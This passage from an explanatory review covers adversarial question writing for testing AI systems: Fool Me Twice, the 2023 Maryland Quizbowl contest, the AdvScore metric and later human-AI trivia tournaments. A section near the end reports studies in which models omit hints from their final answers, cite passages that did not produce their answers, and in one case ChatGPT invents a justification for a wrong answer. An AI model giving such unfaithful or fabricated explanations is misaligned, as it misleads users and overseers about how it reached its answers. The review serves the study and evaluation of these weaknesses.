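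The game produced 12,968 claims about 2,254 pages, and voters chose wrongly 20.4% of the time. Eisenschlos and colleagues compared the claims with FEVER, an earlier fact-checking dataset in which crowdworkers wrote claims such as "Toy Story is incapable of being a film".

| Test | Fool Me Twice | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from the claim alone | 61.9% | 79.1% |
| BERT's accuracy with the right evidence | 78.1% | 93.3% |
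| Evidence found in the top ten passages by TF-IDF | 28.3% | 53.2% |
| Evidence found in the top ten passages by dense retrieval | 51.0% | 58.7% |

Guessing gives about 50% in the first two rows. The wording of the Fool Me Twice claims contained fewer clues to the answer, but some remained, since accuracy from the claim alone was 61.9%. BERT did hardly better when it had to rely on retrieved passages, with accuracy between 61% and 64%.

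The writers had made their evidence harder to find mainly for the type of system they could see. TF-IDF found only about half as much of it as in FEVER, while dense retrieval, which compares learned representations of meaning, did almost as well as it had on FEVER. This differs from the Quizbowl results, where questions written against retrieval also fooled neural models. Dense retrieval can match a paraphrase that shares few words with the evidence, which probably makes rewording less effective against it.

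Eisenschlos and colleagues examined 50 claims that both people and models had got wrong. About a quarter depended on the timing of events, another quarter on other kinds of reasoning, and 22% on paraphrase. In 16%, the claim's writer had steered the retrieval system towards the wrong passage. One claim about the later career of the baseball player Hal Newhouser called him "Prince Hal", which led the system to retrieve text about the nickname instead of his job at a bank. Another 8% relied on disagreements within Wikipedia, such as whether the end of the film *Inception* is a dream.

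Two of the 50 claims had the wrong label, and two more lacked a necessary piece of evidence. More claims may be doubtful, since at least two of the published examples are open to dispute. The claim that the composer Darius Milhaud's child was his second cousin is labelled true because he had married his cousin, but strictly, a first cousin's child is a first cousin once removed. The claim that animal hunts at the Colosseum continued until the 10th century is labelled false, but the evidence shows only that they went on until "at least 523".

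By a later measure from Sung and colleagues, the Quizbowl questions were still harder for models than for people in 2024, but by much less than in 2020. By the same measure, the Fool Me Twice claims had been easier for models than for people since 2022.

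## The Maryland competition of 2023: retrieval and model feedback for authors

In spring 2023, Sung and colleagues at the University of Maryland showed question authors passages from two search systems, answers from two language models and the words that mattered most to a prediction. Human teams and machines, including ChatGPT, then competed to answer the finished questions. Another Maryland group had given Quizbowl writers a similar screen about five years earlier, with feedback from a retrieval system and an RNN. The 2023 authors saw more kinds of feedback and had newer models, but all the live feedback came from models much weaker than ChatGPT.

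### How the contest ran

The organisers advertised for authors three months ahead and offered prizes of $500, $250 and $100 for the best sets of questions. Each set had to include a fixed number of questions from categories such as art, science and sport. The authors wrote 399 questions, of which 184 remained after editing. Eight human teams competed against four machines on those questions.

Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) describe the same contest slightly differently in *ADVSCORE*. They count 182 questions and say that five expert writers from the trivia community wrote all 399. The first paper reports twelve teams of question writers, including some college students.

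### What each panel told the authors

An author first chose a Wikipedia page, whose title became the answer. As the author typed a question, the screen showed search results from TF-IDF, which matches words, and from Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR). A RoBERTa reader model trained on SQuAD sorted the results by relevance.

Two more panels showed answers from language models. DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, took its answer from retrieved text, while Google's T5 answered using only what it had learned in training. When a model's answer didn't match the author's, the screen showed "Fooled This Machine".

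The organisers told authors to revise a question if the intended answer appeared at the top of the retrieval panel. The last two columns of the table add points that follow from how each system works but were not in those instructions.

| Signal | What produces it | What a correct answer suggests | A sensible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF passage | Words shared with the question, especially rare ones | The wording gives the answer away | Replace names and distinctive phrases |
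| DPR passage | Similarity of meaning | A single sentence covers most of the question | Combine facts from different pages |
| DistilBERT's answer | A stretch of retrieved text | The text states the answer plainly | Ask for something the reader has to work out |
| T5's answer | Memory alone | The fact is well known | Use a less familiar fact or add a step |
| Highlighted words | The effect of changing each word on the prediction | The model depends on that clue | Reword the clue and check the answer again |

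The signals are more useful together. If DistilBERT misses an answer that is in the retrieved passage, the failure is in reading rather than retrieval. If T5 is right when both searches fail, more rewording probably won't help, because the model learned the fact in training.

An author learned less about a question's difficulty from a model's wrong answer than from a right one. One question was which company launched its first advertising campaign during the 1984 Super Bowl with an advert inspired by George Orwell's *1984*. DPR found the right evidence, a sentence about the first Mac and the "1984" advert, but the answer taken from it was "Macintosh", the product instead of the company. ChatGPT correctly answered "Apple". An author who stopped when DPR failed would have kept a question that was easy for the stronger model.

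The search could also fail because the right page was missing. DPR searched sentences from what Sung and colleagues describe as the 1,000 most popular Wikipedia pages of 2021 and 2022. An author who chose a less popular page could have made DPR fail without writing a hard question.

The highlights had a different weakness, since they could mark words that people needed to understand the question. In the paper's example, an author is writing a question about Apple, and the screen marks "company" as the word most likely to change the prediction. Removing it might well fool the model, but people would no longer know what kind of answer to give.

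Sung and colleagues kept ChatGPT off the live panels because it responded too slowly. Authors had to finish writing a question before a leaderboard showed them whether ChatGPT had answered it incorrectly. They could also consult ChatGPT in another window, and the organisers knew that some did, but nobody recorded how this affected the questions.

### How people and machines did

| | No machine answered correctly | At least one machine did |
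|---|---|---|
| No human team answered correctly | 73 | 8 |
| At least one human team did | 90 | 13 |

In the largest group, 90 of the 184 questions, none of the machines answered correctly but some of the human teams did. Sung and colleagues take this as evidence that most of the questions were adversarial. They also report that the best human team gave 79 correct answers to the computer team's 21.

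However, one correct human team was enough to put a question in the bottom row. No team of either kind correctly answered another 73 questions, and the count doesn't distinguish questions that were too hard from faulty ones. Fewer than eight human teams may also have attempted each of these questions, since Sung, Fleisig and colleagues report 780 human responses to 182 questions, or about four per question.

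ChatGPT's reported accuracy doesn't fit the table. If all four machines missed 163 of the 184 questions, ChatGPT can have answered at most 21 correctly, or 11%. But Sung and colleagues report 40% in one place, and another of their tables implies 34%. They may have calculated the higher figures on all 399 questions, and editing may then have removed many that ChatGPT could answer, but they don't say so. This unexplained discrepancy casts some doubt on the count of 90.

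### Why authors wrote vague questions

Trivia experts' questions were acceptable 57% of the time, compared with 38% for college students' questions. Sung and colleagues don't report how many questions each group wrote, so it is hard to say how reliable the difference is. It is plausible, though, because trivia writers have practice in making sure that a question has only one answer.

One author asked, "What 1987 hit song contains a line that rhymes with ketchup?" The intended answer was "Never Gonna Give You Up", and ChatGPT answered "Faith" by George Michael. Many songs from 1987 could contain such a line, so the mismatch reveals very little about ChatGPT.

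Vague questions help an author because the screen compares each machine's answer with one intended answer. If a question has ten equally good answers and a machine picks one of them at random, it will match the author's choice 10% of the time. The author will see "Fooled This Machine" the other 90% of the time, although the machine has made no mistake. An author whose honest attempts keep failing can easily win this way, even without intending to cheat.

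False clues work in a similar way. A question about the 2024 Best Picture nominee with a fictional conductor was meant to lead to Lydia Tár, but *Tár* was nominated in 2023. Even a question that Sung and colleagues present as a good one contains a false clue. It asks for a post-apocalyptic film about class struggle on a train, by a Korean director who did not direct *Parasite*. The rest of the description fits *Snowpiercer*, but Bong Joon-ho directed both films, so a model that applies the director clue has to reject *Snowpiercer*.

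Some of the questions that the organisers criticised seem fair. They considered one too subjective because it mentions "one of the most popular and well-known icons in video games", but it also describes a video game movie starring Chris Pratt and Jack Black, which is enough to identify *The Super Mario Bros. Movie*. Another question asks for a substance that can cause burns as a gas, causes vomiting in high doses and is the main component of acid rain by weight. It is labelled as lacking specificity, since many substances fit the first two clues, but only water fits the third.

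Checkers therefore need to judge whether the whole question has one defensible answer. If they rejected every question containing an imprecise word, they would lose good questions and could still miss false clues written in precise words.

According to Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, each of the eight matches began with 30 questions that an expert editor had already filtered. The organisers then removed some after expert players objected to them, for instance as "ill-posed". If no question appeared in two matches, this cut the total from 240 to 182, a loss of about a quarter.

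### Did beating retrieval also beat ChatGPT?

The live panels were useful against ChatGPT only if questions that beat the weaker systems were also more likely to beat ChatGPT. Sung and colleagues argue that they were, because DPR and ChatGPT both failed on 65% of the questions. The table gives their figures with added totals.

| | DPR right | DPR wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT right | 2% | 32% | 34% |
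| ChatGPT wrong | 1% | 65% | 66% |
| Total | 3% | 97% | 100% |

DPR failed on nearly everything. If the two systems' failures had nothing to do with each other, the share of questions on which both failed would be

0.97 × 0.66 = 0.64, or 64%.

The observed 65% is almost the same, so it is not evidence that success against DPR carries over to ChatGPT.

The rest of the table is also inconclusive. ChatGPT failed on 67% of the questions that DPR got wrong and about a third of those that DPR got right, so the two models' failures may be connected. But DPR got only 3% right, which is about six questions if the table covers the 184 and about twelve if it covers all 399. Because the percentages are rounded, ChatGPT's true failure rate on those few questions could be anywhere from about 17% to 50%.

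The results for the other panels have the same problem. On the questions that both DPR and ChatGPT got wrong, T5 was right 4% of the time and DistilBERT was never right. Sung and colleagues take this as a hint that T5 helped authors write questions that stump ChatGPT. But authors revised their questions to make T5 and DistilBERT fail, so low scores for both are to be expected whether or not they helped against ChatGPT.

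Comparing successive drafts of a question would be a better test. Whenever an edit changed DPR's answer from right to wrong, the researchers could ask ChatGPT both versions several times. If ChatGPT failed much more often on the edited version but people did not, beating DPR would be a useful guide for question writers. Comparing the contest questions with ordinary trivia questions by the same writers would also show whether the contest had made the questions harder for ChatGPT.

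### Was the evidence useful to authors?

Sung and colleagues tried to measure the value of the retrieved passages by using ChatGPT as a substitute for a human judge. For each question, they gave it a passage from one of the search systems and asked whether the passage could answer the question and, if so, what the answer was. They then scored the result:

- 0 if ChatGPT found the passage unhelpful and answered incorrectly
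- 1 if it found the passage helpful and answered correctly
- 2 if it found the passage helpful but answered incorrectly

The average was 0.22 for TF-IDF and 0.32 for DPR. The paper concludes that DPR's evidence was "10% more helpful" for writing questions that stump ChatGPT, but the difference is 0.10 points on a scale from 0 to 2, or 5% of the scale.

The averages are also hard to interpret. An average of 0.32 could mean that 32% of the passages scored 1 and none scored 2, in which case the passages would only have helped ChatGPT answer correctly. It could also mean that 16% scored 2 and none scored 1. Whatever the mix, at least 68% of the DPR passages and 78% of the TF-IDF passages scored 0.

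The top score is a doubtful sign of helpfulness. ChatGPT might rate a passage as helpful and then answer incorrectly, either because the passage misled it or because the rating was wrong. Neither case helps an author understand why a draft failed. The scores also come from finished questions, which authors had already edited to keep the right passage away from the top of the list. Feedback is most useful earlier, when the author is deciding what to change.

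To find out whether the panels helped, the organisers would have needed a group of authors who wrote without them. For example, they could have randomly assigned authors to see only whether the machines were right, to see the passages as well, or to see nothing until the end. They could then have compared how many sound questions per hour each group wrote that ChatGPT answered incorrectly. The earlier experiment with edited hotel reviews had such a control group, and some explanations made no difference.

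One panel counted the countries that an author's questions referred to and suggested neglected ones. Sung and colleagues checked the finished questions for an effect and saw no significant change in which countries appeared.

### Missing facts, vague wording and several steps

An author who knows only that a model failed can't tell what kind of weakness the question exposed. For example, one question asked for the American actor who defended his wife with a "slap that was heard around the world" at an awards show, and ChatGPT answered "Brad Pitt" instead of "Will Smith".

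In their main text, Sung and colleagues attribute this error to missing information, but in the caption they attribute it to vague wording. Missing information is the more likely cause, because ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021, before the slap took place in March 2022. Someone who had followed the news would have had little trouble with the wording.

ChatGPT changed its answer to "Will Smith", which was correct, when the researchers added a passage retrieved by either DPR or TF-IDF. DPR's passage described the slap, but TF-IDF's only introduced Smith as an American actor, rapper and producer. ChatGPT may therefore have copied the only suitable name in the passage, so its correct answers don't prove that it was missing only the fact. A better test would add passages about several actors, only one of which mentions the slap.

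The answer to another question was Salvador Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*. The clues were that the painting is surrealist and that people had linked it to a theory of space-time, although a soft cheese melting in the sun had really inspired it. DPR instead found a passage about Georges Seurat, who had drawn on scientific theories of colour, and the resulting answer was *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*. Both the question and the passage include the idea of science inspiring a painting, but Seurat was not a surrealist and the passage does not mention cheese.

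Sung and colleagues attribute DPR's failure to the several steps of reasoning the question requires. The cause may have been simpler, since a system that matches overall meaning can ignore a decisive detail. ChatGPT answered correctly and mentioned Dalí's melting Camembert. Anyone who knows that story can answer in one step, however many clues the author combined.

A clearer case of an unfinished chain is a question that asks for the president of the country that the second letter in BRICS stands for. In the example from Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, GPT-4 answered "Russia" and a person answered "Putin". GPT-4 had found the country but either did not take the last step or misread what it was being asked for.

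Authors can tell these causes apart with a few extra queries. If the model answers each step correctly when asked separately but fails on the full question, combining the steps is probably the problem. If it fails on one step, it may lack the fact that step requires. If it gives a different answer that also fits every clue, the question is vague. In the ketchup example, extra facts or simpler steps wouldn't lead the model to the author's song, because the question doesn't determine which song the author meant.

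By the later paper's count, 57 of the 182 questions required combining known clues and 50 required several steps of reasoning. Another 24 contained new clues, 14 needed logic or calculation, and only five depended on dates or recent events. Paraphrase was the most common difficulty in the 2019 sample but isn't among the 2023 categories. Authors may have used it less because the newer systems could match meaning as well as words, but the two samples can't be compared directly because the categories changed.

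### Why ChatGPT's explanations misled

Sung and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to explain its answers. It supported "Brad Pitt" by describing the slap as a widely reported incident and "a well-known event in popular culture", but there was no such incident involving Pitt. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, so ChatGPT was justifying a name it had already given.

An author who believed this explanation might have tried to distinguish Smith's slap from Pitt's. The retrieved passages were at least real text that the author could check. Sung and colleagues thought ChatGPT's explanations for wrong answers were poor enough to justify leaving them out of the interface.

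ChatGPT's explanations for correct answers were more sensible and often resembled the retrieved passages. Authors most need to understand these cases, because a correct answer means they failed to fool the model. But even a sensible explanation may not describe how the model found the answer.

For example, one question asked which Disney star Liam Hemsworth had married. It added that her show was named after the state whose capital is Helena, and that her most recent hit was about Hemsworth. ChatGPT correctly answered "Miley Cyrus", explaining that the show was *Hannah Montana* and the hit was "Midnight Sky", from 2020. The author probably meant "Flowers", a much bigger hit that Cyrus had released by the time of the contest. Hemsworth's name alone would probably have been enough for ChatGPT to answer correctly, so rewriting the clue about the song would have been wasted effort.

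### Do newer models show why they answered?

Current systems can search the web over many steps, cite their sources and write out long chains of reasoning. These records let an author see far more than in 2023, but studies from 2025 and 2026 have found that they are incomplete and sometimes misleading.

Citations often fail to support the statements they accompany. *DeepTRACE* (2025) examined public search tools and "deep research" systems, which write long reports from many web pages. The deep research systems' citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. A citation can also support an answer but not be its source, because a model may write the answer from memory and then look for a passage that fits.

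*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different passage. A model with 7 billion parameters answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers appended four words from one of its sentences to a passage it had not cited for that sentence, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had cited an article on Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode, although the Ledger article was still among the passages.

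The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of the sentences on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on other web text. Three versions of the model with extra training in search did no better overall. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that these results can be read another way, since citing the passage once it contains the words could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. Even so, an author shouldn't assume that the cited passage led to the answer.

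Systems that write long research reports add another difficulty, because several models handle the information before it reaches the reader. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared what each component of three such systems received with what it wrote. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the component that assembles the report. About 31% of that component's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes. An author reading only the final report might wrongly blame the search. But the method requires the system's internal records, and its automatic verdicts matched human labels on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

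A record of the searches can be more informative than the final citations, provided that the author looks for passages that led the model to its next search. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the party of Hawaii's sixth governor, who passed bills on global warming. The first useful passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The model used Lingle's name in its next search and found the party there. A panel that ranked passages by how well they answered the original question would have put this passage near the bottom.

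To see how common this was, the researchers deleted one passage at a time from the search records of a 7-billion-parameter model and reran each search from that point. They compared the effect of each deletion with how much the same passage helped a model given only that passage and the question. Over 23,322 comparisons, the correlation was −0.026, or practically zero. About 36% of the passages helped the search but didn't help the model given only the passage and the question.

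Some of these effects may be accidental, since a small change in the text can alter what a model does next even if the deleted passage was unimportant. That would push the correlation towards zero. Still, if a name from one passage appears in the next search, the passage probably mattered, and an author may be able to make the question harder by making that name harder to find.

Stated reasoning is the most direct record, but models leave things out of it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. In some versions, the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, so Young could check whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it.

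The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. An earlier study had found only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but used more explicit hints and a different judging method. A second method of judging the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% overall, so the percentages depend on the judging method as well as the model.

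An author who sees only a model's final answer and its explanation could miss the hint that decided the result. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the final answers mentioned it.

These experiments mostly used small or openly available models, and the rates may differ for the leading models of late 2026. But authors can use the same method with any model. They can remove one clue, replace a name or supply a missing fact, then ask the question again several times. A consistent change in the answer is better evidence of what the model relied on than the model's own explanation, and checking for one takes a few more queries.

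## AdvScore: testing whether a question is harder for models than for people

In the Maryland competition, a question with several correct answers could count as fooling a model even when the model had given one of them. Sung and colleagues give the example of "What is a capital of Georgia?", where the answer is Atlanta for the US state and Tbilisi for the country.

The share of people who answer correctly doesn't show whether a question is ambiguous or just hard. "Who founded Tbilisi?" is clear but hard, so it could have the same success rate as the ambiguous question. But people who do well on other questions are more likely to know who founded Tbilisi, while on the ambiguous question they have to guess which Georgia the author meant, like everyone else.

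AdvScore, a metric that Sung and colleagues published in 2025, compares skilled people's chance of answering a question correctly with skilled models' chance. It gives little credit to questions on which skill makes no difference.

### Item response theory

AdvScore starts from item response theory (IRT), which test designers have long used for school and medical exams. The two-parameter version gives the probability that someone answers a question correctly as

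*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ))).

Here β is the answerer's skill, θ is the question's difficulty and γ is its discriminability. When skill equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%, and discriminability sets how quickly it rises as skill increases. For an answerer whose skill is one point above the difficulty, the probability is 88% when γ is 2, 73% when γ is 1, and only 52% when γ is 0.1.

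A program estimates these values from the answers. It starts with random values, predicts which people and models will answer each question correctly, and adjusts the values until the predictions fit the real answers as well as possible. The scale is arbitrary, so a skill of 1.0 is meaningful only relative to the other people, models and questions in the same analysis.

Low discriminability can be a sign of an ambiguous question, but not always. In their 2024 analysis of the Maryland questions, Sung and colleagues found one of the lowest values for a question about who could turn men to stone with a glance. The question isn't flawed, but Medusa is probably too well known for it to separate strong players from weak ones. One of the highest values was for a question whose answer was Manchester, with clues about a British quiz show and the origin of a test for machine intelligence.

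### How the score works

Sung and colleagues calculate the score of a question in four steps:

1. They take the people with above-average skill and average their skill, then do the same for the models.
2. They calculate each group's probability of answering correctly and subtract the models' from the people's. This is the margin, μ.
3. They measure disagreement, δ, among people more than one standard deviation above the average. It is the average distance between these people's individual probabilities and their mean. They divide the margin by 1 + δ.
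4. They multiply the result by 1 + κ, where κ is a bonus for discriminability.

The bonus comes from a standard measure of how much an answer reveals about the answerer's skill, γ²*p*(1 − *p*), added up over all levels of skill. In this version of IRT the total is simply γ, so κ = 1 − e^(−γ). The full formula is

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

Suppose that the skilled people average 1.0 and the skilled models 0.2, and that a question has difficulty 0.6, discriminability 2 and disagreement 0.05.

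- The people's probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or 0.69.
- The models' probability is 1 / (1 + e^(0.8)), or 0.31.
- The margin is 0.38 and the bonus term κ is 0.865.
- The score is 0.38 / 1.05 × 1.865, or about 0.67.

If the two groups swapped skills, the score would be −0.67. An ambiguous question with the same difficulty and a discriminability of 0.1 would score about 0.02, because both groups' chances of answering correctly would be close to 50%. A question also scores near zero if its answer key is wrong and nobody's answer matches it, because the program treats it as extremely difficult for everyone. A dataset's score is the average of its questions' scores.

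The discount for disagreement works less well. Sung and colleagues included it to penalise ambiguous questions, but the formula uses predicted probabilities, which differ most between experts when a question's discriminability (γ) is high. Take two experts with skills of 1.2 and 2.0 and a question of difficulty 1.6. If γ is 2, their chances of answering correctly are 31% and 69%, and the discount lowers the score by 16%. If γ is 0.1, their chances are 49% and 51%, and the discount is about 1%. The clear question therefore loses more than the ambiguous one. Sung and colleagues used the responses directly for people they already knew to be experts, which may reduce the problem.

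The penalty for disagreement can be weak, as one of Sung and colleagues' examples shows. The question asks for the colour of the sky in Ivan Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*, and the answer key says orange, although the sky has several colours. The question's δ of 0.106 lowers its score by only about a tenth, yet Sung and colleagues attribute the modest score of 0.188 to disagreement.

### What the 2024 metric rewarded

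The 2024 analysis used a cruder measure. Sung and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty separately for people and machines, and rewarded question writers for the absolute gap between the two. A question with difficulty 0.8 for machines and −0.4 for people has a gap of 1.2, and so does one with these values reversed. Writers could therefore earn credit for questions that were easy for machines and hard for people.

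By that analysis, 39% of the questions stumped only machines, 36% stumped both machines and people, 11% were easy for both, and 13% stumped only people. Among those that stumped only people, the question with the largest gap was about which early Adidas Yeezy shoe had a space-themed name (Moonrock). AdvScore always subtracts in the same direction, so a question's score drops when machines do better on it than people.

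### Results for four datasets

Sung and colleagues applied AdvScore to AdvQA, the 182 questions left after the Maryland competition, and to three older datasets. TrickMe contains the Quizbowl questions by Wallace and colleagues, and FM2 contains the claims from Fool Me Twice. Bamboogle contains short questions that take two steps to answer, for example finding the second-largest US state by area and then its capital. The ten models ranged from DPR, one of the search systems on the Maryland screen, to GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

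| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin (μ) | Disagreement (δ) | Discriminability bonus (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

Skilled people were 17 percentage points more likely than skilled models to answer an average AdvQA question correctly, but 12 points less likely on Bamboogle. "Skilled models" means all those above the average of the ten, so a positive score doesn't show that people beat the best model.

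In an earlier version of the study, Sung and colleagues used only three models, a different formula, and the best person and best model instead of group averages. AdvQA again came first, with 0.34 when teams heard the questions and 0.31 when people read them online. But FM2 scored 0.03 and TrickMe −0.01, both with the opposite sign from the published table. AdvQA's lead therefore seems fairly secure, but the results for TrickMe and FM2 depend on the method.

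Different people answered each dataset's questions, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Eight teams of trivia experts and some online participants answered AdvQA, 165 crowdworkers answered Bamboogle, and the FM2 answers came from another group's user study. Weaker answerers would lower a dataset's score even if its questions were just as good. A fairer test would give the same people a mixture of questions from all four datasets and estimate every answerer's skill and every question's difficulty together.

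The size of the human sample is also unclear. The paper gives a total of 9,347 human responses, but it reports 10,391 for Bamboogle alone. It reports 1,839 for AdvQA, or about ten per question.

### The decline from 2020 to 2024

Sung and colleagues also recalculated the scores for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding models as they appeared. AdvQA declined least and had the highest score in 2024. TrickMe started highest but fell sharply, and Bamboogle and FM2 had negative scores from 2022 on. Sung and colleagues suggest that Bamboogle became easy because its questions are simple and always need the same two steps. They also suggest that models either became better at checking facts like those in FM2 or had trained on similar questions.

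The 2020 scores exaggerate the decline because they come from only one model, DPR, while the scores for later years also include language models, which can answer from memory. Retrieval systems such as DPR were bound to do badly on both sets, because the TrickMe writers had worked mostly against a retrieval system and the AdvQA writers had revised their questions until DPR failed.

AdvQA was also the newest of the four. Its authors wrote it in spring 2023, so several of the models could not have seen it in training, while TrickMe had been public since 2019. AdvQA's smaller decline may be due as much to its being newer as to the quality of its questions.

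### Which kinds of question lasted

Sung and colleagues labelled each AdvQA question by topic and tactic, then used regression to link the labels to the scores and find out what made the questions hard for models. Commonsense knowledge and "lifestyle" topics such as clothes and decoration contributed most. They also report that models still struggled with questions that need several steps of reasoning.

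The first two findings come from very few questions, since only eight of the 182 are labeled commonsense and eleven are labeled lifestyle. Sung and colleagues' main example asks which play is left after taking four away from "a group including Barnard and Smith". Barnard and Smith are two of the Seven Sisters colleges, so taking away four leaves three, and the answer is Chekhov's *Three Sisters*. The question needs arithmetic and knowledge of two unrelated subjects at least as much as common sense. Sung and colleagues call its score of 0.27 notably high, but it is below the AdvQA average of 0.31.

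The earlier version of the study instead reported weaknesses on recent or time-dependent facts and on film and television. The questions were the same in both versions, so the change must come from the models, the formula or the human answers. The finding about reasoning is better supported, with 50 questions, but it is also the most likely to be out of date. The leading models of late 2026 reason at length before they answer, which none of the ten tested models did by default.

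### How far AdvQA can serve as a benchmark

AdvQA has 182 questions, so it can detect only large differences between models. For a model that answers about half correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly seven percentage points either way. Sung and colleagues point out that other researchers have used IRT on even smaller test sets, including one of 20 items. That is a fair defence of the method, but a small set still can't rank models with similar scores.

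Sung and colleagues designed the metric, collected AdvQA and ran the comparison in which AdvQA came first. They calculated AdvScore only after the questions were finished, so they did not pick questions to raise the result. But they had told the writers how they would judge the questions, and they gave prizes to the sets that scored best on an early form of the metric. Expert players then removed questions they considered faulty. The writers of the other three datasets had different goals, so AdvQA's first place is not surprising.

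The method needs answers from skilled people, which Sung and colleagues name as its main practical limitation. Payments were modest, with $1,100 in prizes for the trivia experts and more than $10 an hour for the crowdworkers. Recruiting enough experts is harder, particularly in specialised subjects. But researchers can reuse the human answers as long as the facts don't change, so updating a score for a new model takes little more than running that model on the questions.

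Nobody seems to have published AdvScores for models newer than those of 2024. Sung's doctoral dissertation, *Creating and Evaluating Human-grounded AI Tools for Challenging and Trustworthy Text* (2025), presents the study again with the same ten models. The score of 0.31 therefore describes the gap in 2024, which has very probably shrunk or reversed since.

### Why one number for skill is not enough

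AdvScore gives each person and model a single skill value. Discriminability is always positive in this version of IRT, so a more skilled answerer has a better chance of answering every question correctly. Every question in a dataset therefore gets a negative margin if the skilled models have a higher average skill than the skilled people, and a positive margin if the people's average is higher. The score can show the size of the lead on each question, but it can't identify questions on which the other side leads.

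The published results largely fit this. All the AdvQA questions had positive scores, although in the live contest machines answered eight questions that no human team answered. On Bamboogle, 45% of people and 17% of models correctly gave the founding date of the university where scientists discovered plutonium, yet the question's score was −0.365. Sung and colleagues take such cases as proof that raw success rates are misleading. More likely, the models did better on Bamboogle as a whole, so under the formula this question had to count as easier for them too.

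One solution is to estimate several skills. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, did this with a system called CAIMIRA. It gives each answerer several skill values and each question a difficulty on every skill. It also gives the question a set of weights that add up to one and represent how relevant each skill is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is the sum over all skills of relevance × (skill − difficulty).

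For example, suppose there are two skills. A person has values of 1 and 0 on them, a model has 0 and 1, and all question difficulties are zero. On a question that weights the skills 0.9 and 0.1, the person has a 71% chance of answering correctly and the model has a 52% chance. Reversing the weights reverses the chances. Each can therefore do better than the other on some questions, which is impossible when skill is a single number.

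CAIMIRA calculates the weights and difficulties from the question's text, its answer and a summary of the answer's Wikipedia page. It can therefore estimate how hard a new question will be before anyone has tried it, which could help question writers. To add a new model, however, researchers have to test it on questions and then retrain CAIMIRA.

### Where people and models were strong in 2024

Gor and colleagues applied CAIMIRA to more than 300,000 responses from 155 quiz players and about 70 AI systems. The researchers made 3,042 items from ordinary Quizbowl questions by adding one clue at a time. Using more than five skills hardly improved the predictions, so they kept five and named each after the questions that relied on it most.

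| Skill | What the questions are like | Who did well |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive recall | Indirect descriptions, often of fiction, with few names | People |
| History and events | Several linked facts about people, places and events | The largest language models, often ahead of people |
| Scientific facts | Concepts from particular fields | People and large models, and search systems that retrieved many documents |
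| Cultural records | Who wrote, painted or led what | Most answerers, since the facts are well known |
| Complex semantics | Complicated sentences that overlap with a Wikipedia page | Search systems |

A history item asks about a man killed by a crossbow bolt while besieging the castle of Châlus-Chabrol. The rare name and specific event help a model that has memorised a lot of text. Items that depend on abductive recall avoid such names, so the answerer first has to guess what the description refers to. The writer who replaced "Karl Ferdinand Pohl" with a job title in the Brahms question made it depend more on this kind of recall.

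Part of people's lead in abductive recall came from pooling their knowledge. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so Gor and colleagues combined many of the players into groups of five, ten or fifteen. When several members had answered the same question, they usually took the majority's answer as the group's. Gor and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 Turbo matched individual players on the abductive recall questions.

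The models may have had an advantage too, because the quiz questions had been public since 2011 and could have been in their training data. For both reasons, the broad pattern is more reliable than the size of any particular gap.

### A later test with newer models

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested this way of writing questions more recently in *AI, Take the Wheel*, though they used neither AdvQA nor AdvScore. They ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced trivia players worked with 16 AI systems, which used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Trivia writers aimed the questions at known weaknesses of AI, including wordplay, cultural references and reasoning about time.

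Each team first answered without help, then saw the answers of two AI teammates. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an AI teammate picked at random. The AI systems' accuracy was more than 20 percentage points above people's on 45% of the questions and more than 20 points below on 11%. Another 18% were hard for both, and the remaining 26% were about as difficult for people as for the AI systems.

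This is not a direct follow-up to the AdvQA result, because the writers wanted questions that would bring out each side's strengths, not just beat the machines. Each question also had only three or four team responses, so many questions could be in the wrong group. Still, the overall result is hard to dismiss, because the models did better than the experts even though experienced writers had set out to exploit the models' weaknesses.

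People had little knowledge that their AI teammates lacked. At least one of the two AI answers was right 77.6% of the time, and including people's own first answers raised this to only 81.2%. Teams were much better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time.

Their judgement was weakest when one AI teammate gave the same wrong answer as they did and the other gave the right one. The team kept its wrong answer in 20 of 31 such cases. People who check adversarial questions could likewise accept a faulty answer key if they see that a model's answer matches it.

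## Writing assistants for annotators

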